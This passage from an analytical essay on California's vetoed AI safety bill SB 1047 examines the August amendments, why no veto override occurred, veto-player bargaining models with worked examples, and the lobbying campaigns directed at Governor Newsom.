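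Anthropic also made a serious argument for reducing enforcement before any harm had occurred. It said AI safety was too new a field for the state to know which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company wanted developers to be free to choose their precautions and to face liability if poor ones contributed to a catastrophe.

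The weakness in this argument is that a company may not be able to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a $50 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save the public $100 million on average, twice what it costs. But if the company could pay at most $10 billion in damages, the precaution would reduce its expected damages by only $10 million. Liability alone would then give it too little reason to act, though it might still do so out of conscience or to protect its reputation. A penalty imposed before harm occurs can provide the missing incentive if the state can tell which precautions are worth requiring, but Anthropic doubted that it could.

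On balance, the amendments reduced the restraint on companies, whether or not they were wise. All three changes that Calvin listed under enforcement favoured developers. Most of the stricter provisions concerned disclosure and audits, which large companies may mind less than penalties. Zeff's article also concluded that the state would have less power over AI laboratories. The amended bill still meets the standard set earlier for a law that counts, since it imposed real duties and allowed an official to seek penalties. It does so by a smaller margin, because a developer could breach some duties without risking the main penalty.

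The Senate passed a version with the Division 32–1 in May, and two Assembly committees approved versions with it 8–0 and 9–1. In late August, when the opposition was much louder, both chambers passed a weaker version without it. Since neither chamber voted on the individual changes, the roll calls can't show how many members wanted them.

Legislators and the governor both gave the companies something they wanted, but the governor gave them much more. Legislators cut some of the bill's penalties and kept most of its duties, while Newsom vetoed the whole bill. The amendments make it harder to argue that the industry influenced only Newsom. They do not show that legislators were unwilling to regulate, because members who wanted to do nothing could have let the bill die in Appropriations.

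The amendments also did not change the selection of models by size and cost, which Newsom would criticise most. Anthropic had accepted the $100 million threshold in July, and in its August letter it defended the focus on large developers. Wiener may have been trying to make the bill acceptable to the governor as well as to the industry, but he gave up enforcement powers without addressing the objection Newsom later raised.

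## Why did the legislature not override the veto?

After Newsom's veto, SB 1047 could become law that year only if two-thirds of all members in each chamber voted to override him. In August, 30 senators had voted for the bill, three more than the 27 needed for an override. In the Assembly, 48 members had voted for it, six short of the 54 needed. That was three times the number of noes, but only 60 per cent of the chamber's 80 seats.

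### Finding six more votes

The Assembly's 62 Democrats could have reached the 54 votes needed for an override without any Republicans. Forty-six of them had already voted for the bill, and the nine who had not voted, including Liz Ortega, who had been ill, were the obvious people to ask. Supporters would have needed six of those nine if the bill's two Republican supporters had stayed with it, and eight if they had not. Either way, nobody who had voted no would have had to change sides.

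An override was therefore numerically possible. But most of the nine had probably chosen not to vote, and voting to override a governor challenges him more directly than voting for a bill he has not yet acted on. Some of the original 48 might also have declined to vote for an override.

In 1994, a veto similarly stood even though the legislature had passed the bill without a dissenting vote. Governor Pete Wilson, a Republican, vetoed a bill by the Democratic senator Art Torres to deport immigrants who were in the country illegally and serving time in California prisons for felonies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wilson's Veto of Deportation Bill Stands as Override Fails*, the Senate voted 27–12 to override, exactly the number of votes it needed. Minutes later, the Assembly's Republicans and a few Democrats refused to let their chamber debate the veto.

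### A veto during the final recess

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four weeks after legislators had gone home. Under the California Legislature's joint rules, the final recess of the two-year session ran from 1 September until the session ended on 30 November 2024. The 60-day limit on reconsidering a veto excludes days in joint recess, so it never began to run. The deadline was instead the end of the session, 62 days after the veto, as Capitol Weekly's *Considering vetoed bills in California* (2025) explains. The newly elected legislature that met in December could not take up the old session's vetoes.

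Legislators could still have acted in those 62 days. The state constitution generally bars either chamber from passing bills after August in an even-numbered year, but it exempts bills the governor has vetoed (Justia, *California Constitution*). The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a list of pending vetoes from 8 October, includes SB 1047, with the number of votes required and the question of whether the bill should become law despite the governor's objections.

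To vote on an override, members first had to end the recess. The Senate's leader (the president pro tempore) and the Assembly speaker could have recalled the legislature by joint proclamation, either on their own or at the request of ten or more members. If either leader refused, those members could have petitioned their colleagues directly, but two-thirds of each chamber would have had to agree to return. Without both leaders' agreement, supporters would therefore have needed 54 Assembly members to hold the vote, the same number they needed to win it.

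Neither route brought members back. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 30 November records the chamber as still in its final recess.

The calendar made an override harder, but it cannot be the main reason overrides are so rare in California. After the first year of a session, the same legislators return in January and have several weeks to override the autumn's vetoes without a special recall, but they hardly ever do. In 2015 Governor Jerry Brown vetoed a bill to let terminally ill patients try experimental drugs, which had passed 76–2 and 40–0, and the legislature let the veto stand. It also let stand Newsom's 2023 veto of a cap on what patients pay for insulin, although no member of either chamber had voted against the bill.

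### The last successful overrides

Overrides were once more common. In *Blakeslee Attempts Veto Override* (2012), Alex Vassar, a historian at the California State Library, lists 34 between 1921 and 2012. Half came in 1933, during a fight over economic policy with Governor James Rolph, and another 11 came under Governor Culbert Olson in 1939 and 1941. The list contains only six after 1941, the last in 1979.

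Some writers date the last override to 1979 and others to 1980, depending on whether they count overrides of spending items. A California governor can veto a whole bill or a single item of spending within one, and the legislature can override either by a two-thirds vote. *Data on California Veto Overrides*, by the lobbyist Chris Micheli, dates the last two overrides of whole bills to July 1979. One bill gave state employees a retroactive pay rise, and the other restricted the sale of insurance by companies that owned banks. The last override of a spending item followed in February 1980.

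Since then the legislature has tried a few times and failed. In 1984 the Senate voted to override a veto of a school bond measure, but the Assembly did not. The vote on Torres's bill followed in 1994. In January 2012 Sam Blakeslee, a state senator, forced a vote to override Brown's veto of his bill and lost 13–22. CalMatters wrote in 2024 that the legislature had not attempted an override since 1979, but that overlooks these three votes. John Pérez, a former Assembly speaker, told Ben Adler in *Will California Lawmakers Ever Again Override A Veto?* that he had twice tried to organise an override and could not find the votes.

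The Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* newsletter reported in 2021 that the Senate's research office had counted 8,710 vetoes over four decades, none of them overridden. Newsom's 169 vetoes in 2022 and 189 in 2024 bring the total past 9,000, even without those of 2023.

### Was SB 1047 one of the 170?

Newsom vetoed 15.7 per cent of the 1,206 bills he received in the year of SB 1047, almost exactly the 32-year average of 15.8 per cent (Micheli, 2024, *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?*). The legislature overrode none of the 189 vetoes, although CalMatters found that 170 of the vetoed bills had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds.

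Whether SB 1047 belongs among the 170 depends on how CalMatters calculated two-thirds, which its article does not explain:

| Share voting aye on SB 1047 | Assembly | Senate | Two-thirds in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of members who voted | 75% (48 of 64) | 77% (30 of 39) | Yes |
| Of all seats | 60% (48 of 80) | 75% (30 of 40) | No |

CalMatters probably measured two-thirds against all seats, because it wrote that the same votes from the same legislators would be enough to override the vetoes, which is true only on that count. SB 1047 would then fall outside the 170 and be one of 11 or 12 vetoed bills that reached two-thirds in only one chamber. That number follows from CalMatters' figure of about 96 per cent for the share of vetoed bills that reached two-thirds in at least one chamber. Some doubt remains because CalMatters corrected the number of votes it gave for an override after publication.

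If that is right, SB 1047 had weaker support than nine in ten of the bills Newsom vetoed that year, and too few votes for an override. But the legislature also did not override his vetoes of the 170 bills that had enough votes.

### Why legislators leave vetoes alone

Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at three California universities, told CalMatters that "unhappy governors tend to issue more vetoes", especially against members who voted to override. Wiener was especially vulnerable because he would need Newsom to sign his future bills. On 28 and 29 September, Newsom vetoed at least four of Wiener's bills, including one on services for refugees and one on speed warnings in new cars.

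Schnur also mentioned party loyalty. Democrats held 93 of the 120 seats, so the party could easily replace a member who defied Newsom. Writing in *The American Prospect* in 2023, David Dayen likewise thought that defying a governor of one's own party could hurt a member's chances at the next election. But loyalty is only part of the explanation. By Vassar's list, 22 of the 34 overrides since 1921 came when the governor's own party controlled both chambers, including all the overrides of Brown in the 1970s. Hawaii's Democrats overrode a Democratic governor in 2021, and Arkansas Republicans overrode a Republican one.

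Brown was politically weak when the legislature last overrode vetoes. The economy was poor, and he was campaigning for president when legislators wanted him in Sacramento. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 1980 that his veto now inspired about as much awe as "a popgun", according to the paper's article *Once California's governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision*.

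Dayen put more weight on the legislature's leaders, who largely decide whether an override comes to a vote. He argued that ordinary members follow them in order to advance. The recall rules gave the leaders even more control in 2024. Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker, and Mike McGuire, the Senate's president pro tempore, both declined to discuss overrides with CalMatters. McGuire was evidently willing to oppose the governor on some things, as he had recently refused, at first, to convene the Senate for a special session that Newsom wanted on petrol prices.

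Pérez blamed term limits, which he said had shifted power from the legislature to the governor. In 2012 voters changed the limits so that new members could stay longer, and in 2018 the Los Angeles Times suggested that lawmakers who expected to outlast the governor might become bolder. By 2024 they still had not overridden a veto, which is evidence against term limits as the main cause.

Some legislators accept the governor's reasons. Micheli found that Newsom attributed 30 per cent of his 2024 vetoes to the budget. Juan Alanis, a Republican Assembly member whose bill was among them, told CalMatters that he could see Newsom's point and would try again the next year. Others may have voted for a bill only to be seen supporting it, and been content to let Newsom stop it.

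Long disuse also discourages new attempts. Suppose a member gains *g* if an override succeeds and loses *r* in the governor's goodwill by joining it, whether or not it succeeds. If *s* is the chance that this member's vote makes the difference, joining pays only when

*s* × *g* > *r*.

After four decades without a successful override, members will reasonably think that the chance of success, *s*, is tiny. If it is 1 per cent, the gain would have to be a hundred times the loss to justify joining an attempt. Most members therefore stay out, the attempt fails or never starts, and the next group of legislators has even less reason to expect success. Wiener made much the same point when he told CalMatters that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen".

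In a 2015 interview with Adler, the political analyst Steve Boilard compared the override to a nuclear deterrent. He said the legislature doesn't need to use it as long as the governor thinks it might. The Senate's leader had just publicly ruled out overriding any of that year's vetoes, which Boilard thought was a mistake. A governor who expects no override can veto a bill without considering how many legislators would defend it.

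### The drug-pricing bill

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 966, a drug-pricing bill that Newsom vetoed a day earlier, makes it possible to check whether AI had anything to do with the lack of an override. SB 966 would have required the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers to obtain a state licence. Wiener wrote both bills, and both had their final votes on the same two days.

| | SB 1047 | SB 966 |
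|---|---|---|
| Assembly ayes (54 needed to override) | 48 | 70 |
| Senate ayes (27 needed to override) | 30 | 38 |
| Veto (2024) | 29 September | 28 September |
| Vote to override | None | None |

The official roll calls in LegiScan's *Votes* show that no Assembly member and only two senators voted against SB 966, which had co-authors from both parties. Susan Bonilla, a former Assembly member who ran the pharmacists' association that sponsored the bill, publicly urged the legislature to override the veto. Wiener called it "a really, deeply bad veto" and said that legislators should be willing to override on important issues from time to time, but he did not ask them to override this one.

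The legislature overrode neither the veto of SB 1047 nor the veto of SB 966, a bill that had far more votes and nothing to do with AI. If legislators let the SB 1047 veto stand because they were reluctant to restrain AI companies, they should have been more willing to override the veto of SB 966.

Legislators let vetoes stand even when no large industry has an obvious stake. In 2023 they accepted the veto of a plan to prepare schools for climate change, which had passed 76–1 and 39–0 and which Newsom said would cost at most $10 million. SB 966, by contrast, had powerful opponents, so comparing it with SB 1047 might only show that legislators give way to industry in general. Health plans, business groups and some unions had stepped up their opposition to SB 966 in the Assembly, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Passes New Restrictions on Drug Middlemen* (2024). AIS Health's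 *Death of a PBM Reform Bill* (2024) reported that an association of large employers that had lobbied against the bill called the veto a "huge win".

The missing override should therefore barely change anyone's view of the legislature. Take the observer from the earlier example who, after the August votes, thought there was a 57 per cent chance that the legislature was committed to the bill. Suppose, generously, that a committed legislature would have overridden this veto one time in ten and a deferential one never. Seeing no override lowers the probability of commitment to

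0.9 × 0.57 ÷ (0.9 × 0.57 + 0.43) ≈ 0.54.

One in ten is almost certainly too high. Newsom vetoed a total of 226 bills in 2021 and 2024 that had passed both chambers with two-thirds majorities, and the legislature overrode none of those vetoes. If the chance were one in a hundred, the observer would stay at about 57 per cent.

SB 1047 was six Assembly votes short of the number needed for an override, while SB 966 had 16 to spare. That difference makes the shortfall more informative about SB 1047. It reflects real division over the AI bill, but the division was already visible in the roll call of 28 August, a month before the veto.

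Wiener responded to the veto of SB 966 by writing another bill, SB 41. It passed the Senate 24–0 and the Assembly 55–1 the following year, according to his office's *Legislature Sends Senator Wiener's Nation-Leading Bill To Crack Down on Prescription Drug*, and became law with Newsom's signature. If those counts are final, SB 41 had fewer ayes than SB 966 in both chambers, and too few in the Senate to override a veto.

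## Why would opponents of a bill concentrate on one official?

SB 1047 needed the approval of the Assembly, the Senate and Governor Newsom to become law, so its opponents could stop it by persuading any one of them to refuse. A veto was almost certain to stand, because California's legislature had not overridden one for more than four decades. By September 2024 both chambers had passed the bill, so Newsom was the only person left to persuade.

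Political scientists have developed general theories of who can block a law. These theories help explain why opponents would focus on a governor, but also imply that a single veto reveals little about what the governor wants.

### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) uses veto players to compare how easily countries can change their policies. A veto player can be an individual or a group that decides by majority vote, such as a legislative chamber. Constitutions create some veto players, and party politics creates others, such as the parties in a coalition government.

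Tsebelis measures the room for change by the "winset" of the status quo, the set of policies that could defeat the existing law. Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because the new player can block proposals that the others accept but cannot pass any that they reject. Moving two veto players further apart along the same line cannot enlarge it either. But disagreement within a chamber tends to leave more room for change, because different majorities can form behind different proposals. A governor decides alone, so supporters who fail to persuade him cannot seek a different majority. Tsebelis also noted that institutions may respond more slowly than even a large majority would like.

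Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, warned that counting veto players can mislead, because a veto makes no difference to the outcome if its holder's position lies among those of the other players. He calls this the absorption rule. Suppose California's Assembly wanted a slightly milder law than the Senate did, and the governor wanted a much milder one. The Assembly's position would then lie between the other two, so its veto would add nothing. SB 1047 formally faced three veto players, but on these assumptions only Newsom's views limited what could become law.

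Tsebelis's theory takes each veto player's preferences as given. He sets aside cases where players accept a policy they dislike in exchange for something else, such as a promise on a future issue, because almost any outcome would then be possible. The theory can therefore show whose refusal is enough to stop a bill, but not whether lobbying can produce that refusal.

### A worked example

A legislature that can override vetoes does not always need the governor's agreement, so the members who decide an override also matter. Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* that the pivotal vote on a bill is the one that lets supporters override a possible veto or end a filibuster (the US Senate's practice of blocking a bill by prolonging debate), rather than the one that gives it a simple majority. He also argued that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both the legislature and the executive,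 as the Democrats did in California.

Krehbiel places all policies on a single line. He defended such a simple model by arguing that a simple answer to a difficult question is better than no answer.

Positions on AI regulation can be placed on a line from 0 (no duties on developers) to 10 (strict duties). In this illustrative example, the status quo is at 1 and the bill is at 8. Each person has a preferred point and supports whichever policy is nearer to it. The median legislator, who has half the other members on each side, is at 7, and the governor is at 4. The pivotal override member is at 4.2. A third of the members want milder rules than this member does, so supporters cannot reach two-thirds of the chamber without this member's vote.

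| | Preferred point | Distance from status quo (1) | Distance from bill (8) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median legislator | 7 | 6 | 1 | Bill |
| Pivotal override member | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | Status quo |
| Governor | 4 | 3 | 4 | Status quo |
| A slightly stricter governor | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | Bill |

The bill passes because the median legislator much prefers it to the status quo. The governor, whose position is 4, vetoes it because the status quo at 1 is closer to that position than the bill at 8. The override fails because the legislator whose vote would decide it, at 4.2, is also closer to the status quo.

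A governor at 4.6 would have signed, because the dividing point is 4.5, halfway between the status quo and the bill. A shift of just over half a point in the governor's position therefore reverses the result, even if no legislator changes position. Opponents only have to move a governor at 4.6 to just below 4.5, where he would still want much stricter rules than the existing ones. Supporters could win over a governor at 4.4 with a similarly small shift.

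The veto in this example shows only that the governor is below 4.5. A governor at 0, who wants no duties at all, would veto the bill, and so would a governor at 4.4. Under the unwillingness reading, the governor is at about 1 or below and would reject any stricter law. Under the bill-specific reading, he could be at 4 and prefer any law between 1 and 7 to the status quo. One veto is not enough to show which reading is correct.

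A single line from lenient to strict also fits Newsom's stated objection rather loosely, because he objected to selecting models by size and cost, which is partly a separate matter from how strict the duties are. Tsebelis uses two dimensions in his own examples, such as the sizes of the defence and social security budgets. Here, a second dimension could run from rules based on a model's size to rules based on its use. The August amendments made SB 1047 milder but barely moved it along that dimension. If Newsom cared mainly about that dimension, cutting the penalties further would not have won his signature, and he might have signed an equally strict bill that applied to risky uses.

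### How many people would opponents have had to move?

Once the bill reached the floor, opponents could have stopped it by removing eight of its 48 ayes in the Assembly, where it needed 41, or ten of its 30 in the Senate's concurrence vote, where it needed 21. Otherwise, they needed only the governor to veto it. They would also have to prevent an override of the veto, but the bill's 48 Assembly votes were already six short of the number required for one.

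Persuading eight legislators may be no harder than persuading the governor, because opponents can lobby all 48 supporters and need to win over any eight of them. The table assumes that opponents have the same chance of persuading each official they lobby, and that each legislator decides independently.

| Chance of turning any one official | Chance of turning at least 8 of the 48 | Chance of turning the governor |
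|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 77% | 20% |

If opponents have little chance of persuading any one person, they are much more likely to stop a bill by lobbying the governor than by lobbying the Assembly. If their chance of persuading each person is 10 per cent, the two approaches are about equally likely to work, but the Assembly requires lobbying 48 people instead of one. At 20 per cent, the Assembly is the better target. The low figures are probably more realistic for SB 1047, because the 48 members who voted for it had already resisted the campaign against it. However, legislators follow their leaders and one another, so if opponents had won over a few influential members, others might have followed.

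Research on vote-buying, which covers favours and campaign help as well as money, suggests another reason why opponents might turn to the governor. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder argued in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) that a bill's supporters may find it cheaper to win more votes than they need, because opponents then have to turn more members. We can apply their argument here by assuming that opponents will offer help worth at most $1 million. If the bill has exactly 41 ayes, they can offer all of it to any one supporter, so the bill's side has to match $1 million for each of the 41, or $41 million. If it has 48 ayes, opponents have to turn eight members and can offer each only $125,000, which the bill's side can match for all 48 with $6 million.

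The same reasoning applies to political support and attention, although legislators do not simply sell their votes to the highest bidder. Votes beyond a majority make a bill much easier to defend in the chamber, but they don't protect it from a veto unless there are enough for an override. SB 1047's wide majorities could therefore have made Newsom a more attractive target.

### Why do vetoes happen at all?

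The simplest version of the model predicts that vetoes never happen. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, work backwards from the end of the process. The override member supports any bill closer to her position than the status quo is. The governor signs any bill he prefers to the status quo, and also any bill the legislature would enact over his veto. Legislators who know this choose the bill they like best among those that will become law.

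In the example, the governor would accept anything up to 7 and the override member anything up to 7.4. Let *q* be the status quo, and let *c*, *p* and *o* be the positions of the median legislator, the governor and the override member. When the legislature wants stricter rules than the other two, and all three want stricter rules than the status quo, Cameron and McCarty's formula for the best bill is

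min{*c*, max{2*o* − *q*, 2*p* − *q*}} = min{7, max{7.4, 7}} = 7.

A legislature controlled by its median member would therefore pass a bill at 7 and get exactly the law it wanted. It would have no reason to pass a bill at 8, which is further from its position and it knows will fail.

Cameron and McCarty point out that the number of vetoes does not show how powerful the veto is. A governor who never vetoes a bill may be getting his way because legislators give in before he has to act. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, quote the political theorist Herman Finer, who thought it would be unsurprising if the veto became an "ever-present, if unuttered, threat to promoters of bills".

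Charles Cameron explains real vetoes by legislators' uncertainty about what the executive will accept. They pass a tougher bill than they need to, hoping he will sign it, and sometimes they misjudge him. In the simplest case, with no override, whether this gamble is sensible depends on how much they would have to concede to be sure of his signature.

Suppose the author of a bill controls its text and wants a law at 8 on a scale of strictness. He thinks the governor is either at 4.6, and will sign a bill at 8, or at 4, and will accept nothing stricter than 7. A bill at 7 is safe but falls one point short of what the author wants. A bill at 8 risks a veto, which would leave the status quo, seven points short. He should take that risk only if the chance of a veto is below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. But if the tougher possibility is a governor at 2, who would accept nothing stricter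 than 3, the safe bill falls five points short. The author should then risk a veto even if the chance of one is as high as 70 per cent.

With Newsom's intentions unclear, it would have been reckless for Wiener to risk a veto just to avoid a small concession. Taking that risk would have been more reasonable if he thought that getting Newsom's signature would mean giving up something central, such as the bill's focus on the largest models.

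Legislators may also want a veto because it can change how voters see the executive. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, studied negotiators who send signals to a third party, such as voters. By passing a bill that the executive is sure to reject, legislators can show voters that his views are further from theirs than they had realised. As Cameron and McCarty explain, this works only if voters are uncertain about his views and he cares more about the policy than the legislators do. The model also implies that such vetoes are more common in election years and lower the executive's approval. However, in the survey experiment in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, people who learned that Congress had provoked a veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure.

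SB 1047 passed in an election year but otherwise fits this explanation badly. Newsom and the legislative majorities belonged to the same party, and legislators who only wanted to provoke a veto would have had little reason to weaken the bill first.

Third, the executive may change his position after legislators have correctly judged what he would accept. A governor whose position is 4.6 when the bill passes may have moved to 4 by the time he has to decide. Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, found a clear example in a bill to protect government whistleblowers. The acting budget director officially endorsed it in a letter to House leaders, but President Reagan then vetoed it.

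Gilmour used press reports from the time of each bill's final passage to test the competing explanations. He reasoned that legislators had not misjudged the president if everyone expected a veto, and had not staged the veto for an audience if the president's intentions were in doubt. He covered six Congresses between 1987 and 2000 and left out minor bills.

| What reports said when the bill passed | Vetoes |
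|---|---|
| Veto certain or expected | 30 |
| President had threatened a veto | 17 |
| President's intentions uncertain | 13 |
| President had given no warning, or had supported the bill | 3 |
| Bill had two-thirds support, but the veto stood | 9 |
| Congress overrode the veto | 6 |

Gilmour concluded that politics before an audience explained far more vetoes than uncertainty did, and he counted 28 of the 47 expected or threatened vetoes as likely cases of it. Reports that a veto was expected or threatened seem to have been reliable. Of the 86 fairly important bills he examined that became law, observers had considered none certain to be vetoed, and only one had passed under a veto threat. However, the president faced a Congress controlled by the other party throughout the period, so Gilmour's proportions may not apply to a state where one party holds both the legislature and the governorship.

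His test is still useful for a single bill. Under his rules SB 1047 is an uncertain case, which counts against the idea that the veto was staged. The test doesn't show whether legislators misjudged Newsom or whether he moved during September, and this matters for the veto-player reading. Lobbying Newsom after the bill passed changed nothing if he was at 4 all along, but if he began the month at 4.6, whatever moved him decided the outcome.

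### Is a governor really the easiest target?

A governor may be harder to persuade than a legislative committee, even though he is only one person. He answers to voters across the state, the press reports his decisions, and he has to give reasons for a veto. Companies that wanted to stop the bill quietly would have preferred the Assembly's appropriations committee, which could have held it without explanation. The opponents may have focused on the governor later only because his decision came last.

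The governor's statewide role can also help opponents. He has to consider California's whole economy, so warnings about jobs and investment may worry him more than they worry a legislator whose district has few technology companies. Because he is visible, being seen to give in to an industry hurts him politically, but voters will also blame him if the industry leaves. Which pressure is stronger depends on the governor and the issue.

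Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky argued in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010) that additional veto players can weaken special interests, because a group that wants to change the law must win the agreement of every veto player. Their argument would apply to an AI company seeking, for example, immunity from lawsuits. It is less reassuring about SB 1047, because most of the bill's large opponents wanted the law to stay as it was, and for that they needed only one veto player to refuse.

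Once a safety law is in force, it becomes the status quo, and the same veto players can block attempts to weaken it. Tsebelis takes no general view on whether this stability is good, since that depends on whether the existing law is worth keeping. Suppose California had enacted a law at 7 on the earlier scale, and a later election moved the median legislator to 3 and brought in a governor at 6. The new governor would accept milder rules only down to 5, because anything below that is further from his position than the existing law. Without a two-thirds majority, the legislature could weaken the law only half as much as it wanted. A governor at 7 or above would block any weakening.

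This protection is weaker if officials can relax a law without changing the statute. Under SB 1047, a board made up mostly of the governor's appointees would have had to approve regulations, so companies that wanted milder rules after the bill became law would still have had a reason to lobby him.

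## Who tried to influence the governor, and did it decide the outcome?

Opponents of SB 1047 began asking Newsom for a veto before the legislature passed it. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in June, Anjney Midha noted that the governor's signature could make the bill law. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August, almost two weeks before the Assembly voted. As Newsom considered the bill in September, industry figures on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office heavily, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

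Much of this campaign is on the public record. But the lobbying decided the outcome only if Newsom would otherwise have signed the bill, and there is far less evidence about that.

### The requests for a veto

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the congressional letter. The other signers were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on extreme, hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring misinformation and deepfakes. They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what people do with open-source models. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes the letter and reports that Lofgren and Newsom sat together at the Democratic National Convention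 a few days after she sent it.

Lofgren also lobbied the legislature. *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) lists a letter that she and Eshoo sent to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, on 19 August. Rivas voted for the bill nine days later. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Jeremy White and Lara Korte, 2024) reported that Lofgren personally urged other lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote.

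Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, represented San Francisco and was close to Newsom. In August she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED. White and Korte wrote that many people saw this as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who might compete with Pelosi's daughter for her seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections", and her motive remains a matter of speculation. She praised the veto less than an hour after Newsom issued it. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed the bill and warned that it would hurt the city's economy, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

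Trade groups wrote one letter after another:

- Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote. Its signers included the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.
- SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from groups representing technology and information companies, followed on 30 August. It warned of damage to innovation, California's economy and national security.
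- NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024), from the National Venture Capital Association, went out on 12 September, three days after the bill reached Newsom.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to the governor. Andreessen Horowitz tried to mobilise voters through a website, stopsb1047.com, which had a form letter they could send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

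Many of these opponents cited other opponents. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source developers. The members of Congress and Pelosi cited her article, according to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill. *Lies and deception*, an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, pointed out that OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members in its letter of opposition. A governor who counted these as separate judgments would have overestimated how many people had independently examined the bill.

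Some of the claims were also wrong. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The bill's criminal provision covered only lying to the state, until the August amendments removed it. Li's claim about shutdowns did not match the final text, because the shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. But Newsom repeated neither claim when he explained his veto, so there is little reason to think that they decided it.

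### Money and private contact

The totals in lobbying reports don't show how much companies spent trying to influence the governor on SB 1047. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying from January to June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that sum covered lobbying of the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

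Google's spending then rose to $10.7 million from July to September, its highest for any quarter in California, as Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reported. All interests spent nearly $168 million lobbying the state in those months, by CalMatters' count, so Google accounted for about 6 per cent. Its filing listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies without a breakdown, according to LAist, so it doesn't show how much Google spent on any one bill.

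Google had another large fight that summer, against AB 886, a bill that would have made technology platforms pay news outlets for their content. Legislators shelved the bill after a deal under which Google and the state expected to spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research. Newsom took part in that deal. The filing does not show whether Google spent most of its record sum on AB 886.

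Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision. The legislators had already voted on the bill, and Newsom was not among the recipients. The gifts may have bought goodwill for later, but they are poor evidence that Google influenced the veto.

Newsom's ties to technology donors predated SB 1047. More than half a dozen executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall election in 2021, the Los Angeles Times reported. They included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047. White and Korte wrote that the bill's opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant hired by Andreessen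 Horowitz, as one of these lobbyists. Kinney co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors and previously worked in the governor's office, according to a profile in Capitol Weekly. His hiring suggests that Andreessen Horowitz wanted access to Newsom, but it doesn't show what Kinney told Newsom or whether it affected the governor's decision.

Reports of Conway's private role are weaker still. Transformer wrote that he "reportedly lobbied hard" against the bill and seemed to threaten Wiener's career. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote only that he "apparently" lobbied. Neither gives a date, meeting or document. Conway's opposition and donation are on record, but the accounts of pressure and a threat are hearsay. Even if the threat was real, it was aimed at the bill's author, not the governor.

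In mid-September, Newsom watched two AI leaders argue about the bill backstage at a conference. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had gone back and forth as he listened, and that with bills like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant this literally, he was conceding that a persuasive caller could decide the outcome. But he may have been joking, or trying to sound open to both sides before disappointing one of them.

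That month, Newsom discussed AI regulation on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and godfather of Newsom's oldest child. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness," Newsom told him. Neither Politico nor the Los Angeles Times reports that Benioff asked for a veto.

### The campaign for signing

The bill also had many well-known supporters. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, calling its requirements "feasible and appropriate". The group was small compared with those companies' workforces, but its members had relevant knowledge, and some were contradicting their own employers.

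More than 120 Hollywood figures, including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and J. J. Abrams, signed another letter. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote in support, and the Los Angeles Times editorial board endorsed the bill. Campaigners counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would probably have covered, said supporting it was "a tough call".

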